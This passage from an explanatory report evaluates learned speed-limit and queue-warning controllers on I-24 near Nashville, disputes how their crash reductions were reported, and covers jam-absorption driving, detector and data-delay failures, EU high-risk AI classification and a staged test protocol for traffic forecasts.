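The controller sets speed limits without forecasting traffic. Every 30 seconds, each gantry receives the current speed at two nearby radar sensors, the share of time that vehicles are present there, and the limit set by the next gantry downstream. It then sets a limit between 30 and 70 mph. Drivers get an early warning because the sensors are further down the road.

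Zhang and colleagues checked the warnings against virtual trips computed from camera data for 15 weekday mornings. A trip needed a warning if the vehicle slowed below 30 mph before the next gantry, and the warning was correct if the sign showed 30 mph as the vehicle passed. A 30 mph sign was false if the vehicle stayed above 40 mph.

| Controller | Input | Checked against | Correct warnings given | False share of warnings |
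|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | radar | radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | radar | cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules | radar | cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | cameras | cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The learned controller missed 11.4 percent of the cases that needed a warning, compared with 25.6 percent for the older rules. But when Zhang and colleagues scored the controller against its own radar, it seemed to miss only 2 percent. An operator who tests a system with the same sensors that feed it can therefore overlook most of its misses.

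Better input data also cut the misses by almost half, without any forecasting. Before an operator relies on a forecasting network, there should be evidence that it helps more than finer measurements would.

The measure counts vehicles already deep inside a jam together with those approaching its end, so 88.6 percent may overstate the result for the first drivers to reach a new queue. The response time to unexpected jams is more relevant to those drivers. The learned controller reacted in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older rules.

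The local traffic management centre requires posted speed limits to stay close to actual speeds so that drivers can understand them. A controller that predicted a jam in ten minutes therefore could not lower the limit much while traffic was still moving at 70 mph.

### Disagreement about the crash figures

The signs went live in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before with crashes in the year after. Crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month at times when the signs showed reduced limits, or would have shown them in the earlier year. At other times, crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The paper's headline 26 percent reduction apparently comes from adding the 14 percent fall to the 12 percent rise. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 percent.

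If crashes occur independently, chance alone would produce a difference like that between 18.4 and 15.8 about one time in eight. Secondary crashes, which happen in the traffic disruption after an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, which is much harder to explain by chance. But the learned controller ran for only the last three and a half months of that year, so these figures mostly reflect the older rules.

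Two further reports on the same road differ widely. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) repeats the 50 percent drop in secondary crashes and estimates $4.98 in benefits per dollar spent. Gu and Han's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025), a University of Tennessee study that the department funded, found a 13.8 percent drop and a return of $1.13 per dollar.

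Part of the gap arises because the department assumed a life of 15 years and a discount rate of 3.1 percent, while Gu and Han assumed 10 years and 7 percent. With Gu and Han's assumptions, the department's benefit estimates would give a ratio of about 3. Most of the rest probably comes from different estimates of how many crashes the system prevented and what crashes cost.

Gu and Han also found that rush-hour congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suspect that the cautious speed limit settings are the cause. Growing traffic is another possible reason, since the distance driven towards Nashville rose by 10.3 percent.

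Crashes also fell with sign systems in other states. Cho, Robartes and Fontaine (2025) evaluated the variable speed limits on I-95 in Virginia in *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95 Variable Speed Limit System*. The rate of fatal and injury crashes there fell by 22 percent, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). In a presentation, the Tennessee Department of Transportation (2023) cited 44 percent fewer crashes with a queue-warning system in Texas. These figures are for whole sign systems, so they can't show what a forecast would add.

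### Meeting a wave at the right moment

Dissolving a wave requires more foresight than warning about one. In jam-absorption driving, one vehicle, such as a police car, slows down well before it reaches a wave and holds back the traffic behind it. Fewer vehicles then reach the wave, and it dissolves.

The vehicle has to lose as much time by driving slowly as it would have lost in the wave. If traffic in the wave stands still, He's geometry gives the duration of the slow drive as

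T = D × v / (v − u)

where D is how long the wave stops traffic at a fixed point, v is the speed of the surrounding traffic and u is the vehicle's reduced speed. For a two-minute wave, with v at 90 km/h and u at 60 km/h, the vehicle has to drive slowly for 6 minutes and 6 km. If the wave really lasts three minutes, it needs 9 minutes and 9 km.

The wave's speed matters just as much. Suppose the vehicle should meet the wave 5 km upstream of the detector that measured it. At 15 km/h, the wave takes 20 minutes to get there. If it actually moves at 14 km/h, it takes 21.4 minutes, and a vehicle timed for 20 minutes runs into traffic that is still standing. If it moves at 16 km/h, the road clears more than a minute early, and the vehicle holds back the traffic behind it unnecessarily.

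He sends out the vehicle only after a detector has confirmed the wave, so the plan does not require forecasting when a wave will start. It extrapolates the path of an existing wave in a straight line. He has tested the plan only in simulation, but a related method has worked on a real road. Zhang and colleagues report that SPECIALIST, an algorithm that uses shock wave theory to set speed limits, resolved nearly 80 percent of the waves it acted on along 14 km of the Dutch A12.

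### Failures that a fixed test set misses

In a control room, data can arrive late or incomplete, and people may react to the forecast. Tests on archived data don't include those reactions, and they usually don't include late or missing data either.

Detectors fail often. About a tenth of the readings in METR-LA are missing. If detectors are 0.8 km apart and one goes dead, the system detects a wave moving at 15 km/h about three minutes later than usual. A detector stuck at 90 km/h is worse, because the model receives a reading that looks valid. Gu and Han found the older radar data near Nashville so limited that they used speeds from vehicles to compare travel times.

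Data also arrive late. Near Nashville, the control room recorded unexpected jams an average of more than nine minutes after they began, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. How much a delay matters depends on the use. In Google Maps, using forecasts up to two minutes old did not measurably reduce accuracy, but for a queue warning the same delay matters, because the back of a queue can move almost the whole distance between gantries in two minutes.

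Roads and travel habits also change. The average rush-hour trip towards Nashville took 26.1 minutes in the year to June 2022 and 32.5 minutes two years later, so a forecast based on the first year's average would have been more than 6 minutes too low. Elsewhere on the same road, after engineers lengthened an exit ramp, the average rush-hour speed beside it rose by 19.2 percent. A network trained before the change might keep forecasting a jam there. Models don't always become less accurate with age, though. The Amsterdam networks, trained on 2018 data, had slightly smaller errors in 2022 than in 2019.

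People can also feed false data to a forecast. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a jam on a nearly empty street. Forecasts that rely on few reporting vehicles are especially vulnerable to this. If 4 percent of vehicles report in a lane carrying 1,800 an hour, only six reports arrive in five minutes. Adding six false reports of 10 km/h would lower the average speed from 90 km/h to 50. A loop detector's readings are harder to falsify from outside, but someone with access to the network could still alter them.

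The hardest failure to test for occurs when drivers respond to the forecast. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour are heading for a bottleneck that can handle 1,900, and the operator correctly forecasts a jam. If 10 percent of the drivers take another route, only 1,800 vehicles an hour arrive and no jam forms. The forecast then looks like a false alarm, although it prevented the jam. If 30 percent divert and the other route has room for only 300 more vehicles an hour, the additional 600 cause a jam there instead.

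Advice based on current conditions would then send drivers back. The Tennessee Department of Transportation describes such swings between routes as a known risk of corridor management. In an earlier project, IMIS, the swings were so severe that engineers had to correct them before the evaluation could continue.

Drivers may also ignore the speed limits on the signs. Gu and Han found that compliance was lowest in the fast lane, especially among morning commuters. A model that assumes everyone obeys would overestimate how much a lower limit slows the traffic reaching a queue.

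### Law and official guidance

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in road traffic management. Their providers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) interpret this category as covering only systems that directly protect people or property from physical harm and are used by a road authority or traffic-system operator that an EU country has officially identified as critical.

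The examples in the draft suggest an answer for most of the five uses:

- Arrival times and route advice probably fall outside the category, because they only inform drivers.
- Ramp metering and automatic speed limits probably fall inside it. The draft includes systems that monitor traffic and adjust traffic lights accordingly.
- Queue warnings are less clear. A system that switches on the signs by itself has a strong safety function, but one that only alerts an operator may fall outside.

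The draft excludes a platform that analyses traffic without triggering changes in how the operator manages it, and a system that warns an electricity control room of a likely outage but leaves the decision to staff. The same forecasting network could therefore be outside the category while an operator reads its output, but inside it once the network sets speed limits automatically. This is a weak dividing line for safety, because a busy operator may act on a wrong forecast just as an automated system would.

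The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). According to another law firm, Arthur Cox, the deadline for road traffic and the other areas in the same annex has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

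According to Zhang and colleagues, the US federal manual on traffic signs allows speed limits that warn of a slowdown to drop by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next. This makes the signs easier to follow, but signs based on a completely wrong forecast could still comply. *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), a US Department of Transportation summary of field results, reports the 14 percent fall in crashes near Nashville. An agency that reads only this headline figure would not learn that the total number of crashes stayed the same.

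### A test protocol

An operator could require the following steps, in this order.

1. **Define the decision.** Before anyone runs the model, the operator writes down the action, the prediction horizon, the probability that triggers the action and the results that would count as a pass. For a queue warning, a pass might mean warning 90 percent of the drivers who are about to meet a queue, with at most one false warning a day.

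2. **Compare with cheap alternatives.** These include persistence, the historical average, a linear model with the time of day, and the rules that the control room already uses. For existing fronts, the model should also beat a forecast that shifts the front along the road at its measured speed. For onset, it should beat a simple curve that relates the risk of breakdown to flow.

3. **Score onset and propagation separately.** The tester selects cases by what was known when the model made the forecast: free-flowing traffic close to capacity for onset, and a queue already visible downstream for propagation. For each horizon, the results should give the share of jams caught, the number of false alarms per day and how often jams follow a forecast of, say, 30 percent. Overall MAE and overall coverage can't replace these figures.

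4. **Measure timing errors with independent data.** The tester matches each forecast front with an observed one and reports the typical error and the worst tenth, and counts the fronts that have no match. Cameras or extra detectors on a short stretch of road are enough for this. They should not be the sensors that feed the model.

5. **Damage the inputs on purpose.** The tester removes detectors, freezes others at their last reading, delays all data by 2, 5 and 10 minutes, and adds false vehicle reports. A further test uses data from after a change to the road, such as a new lane or a longer ramp.

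6. **Run the model live without control.** The model receives real data as they arrive, but its output reaches neither drivers nor the staff who control traffic. The team near Nashville tests each new version in this way for about a month.

At many sites, a month is too short to judge how well a forecast predicts the onset of congestion. With n onsets and a true hit rate of 80 percent, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). A site with one onset every two days has 15 in a month, which gives a margin of 20 percentage points. Halving the margin to 10 points would take 61 onsets, or four months. At the Czech roadworks, with 2.7 onsets a day, it would take 23 days.

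7. **Alternate control on the real road.** In randomly chosen weeks, the forecast controls the signs, and in the others the existing rules do. This includes the response of drivers and never leaves them without warnings. It also avoids a problem in Tennessee, where the department could not switch the system off to collect comparison data.

Crashes are too rare to be the main measure in a trial. With 18.4 crashes a month, a trial would need to run for more than three years under each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14 percent reduction. It would produce results much sooner by measuring missed warnings, hard braking and travel times on both the motorway and the parallel roads.

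8. **Test the fallback in the rush hour.** If data are too old or too many detectors fail, the system should switch to simple rules that use current measurements, and tell the staff that it has done so. Safety checks also have to catch impossible or confusing outputs. On the eastbound side near Nashville, leaving out gantries with lower maximum limits, such checks changed 2.4 percent of the learned controller's decisions over the whole day but 13.5 percent in the rush hour.

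The operator should repeat steps 3 and 4 every few months and after any change to the road or the sensors. If the model no longer beats the simple alternatives, the operator should switch to the fallback until someone has retrained and retested the model.
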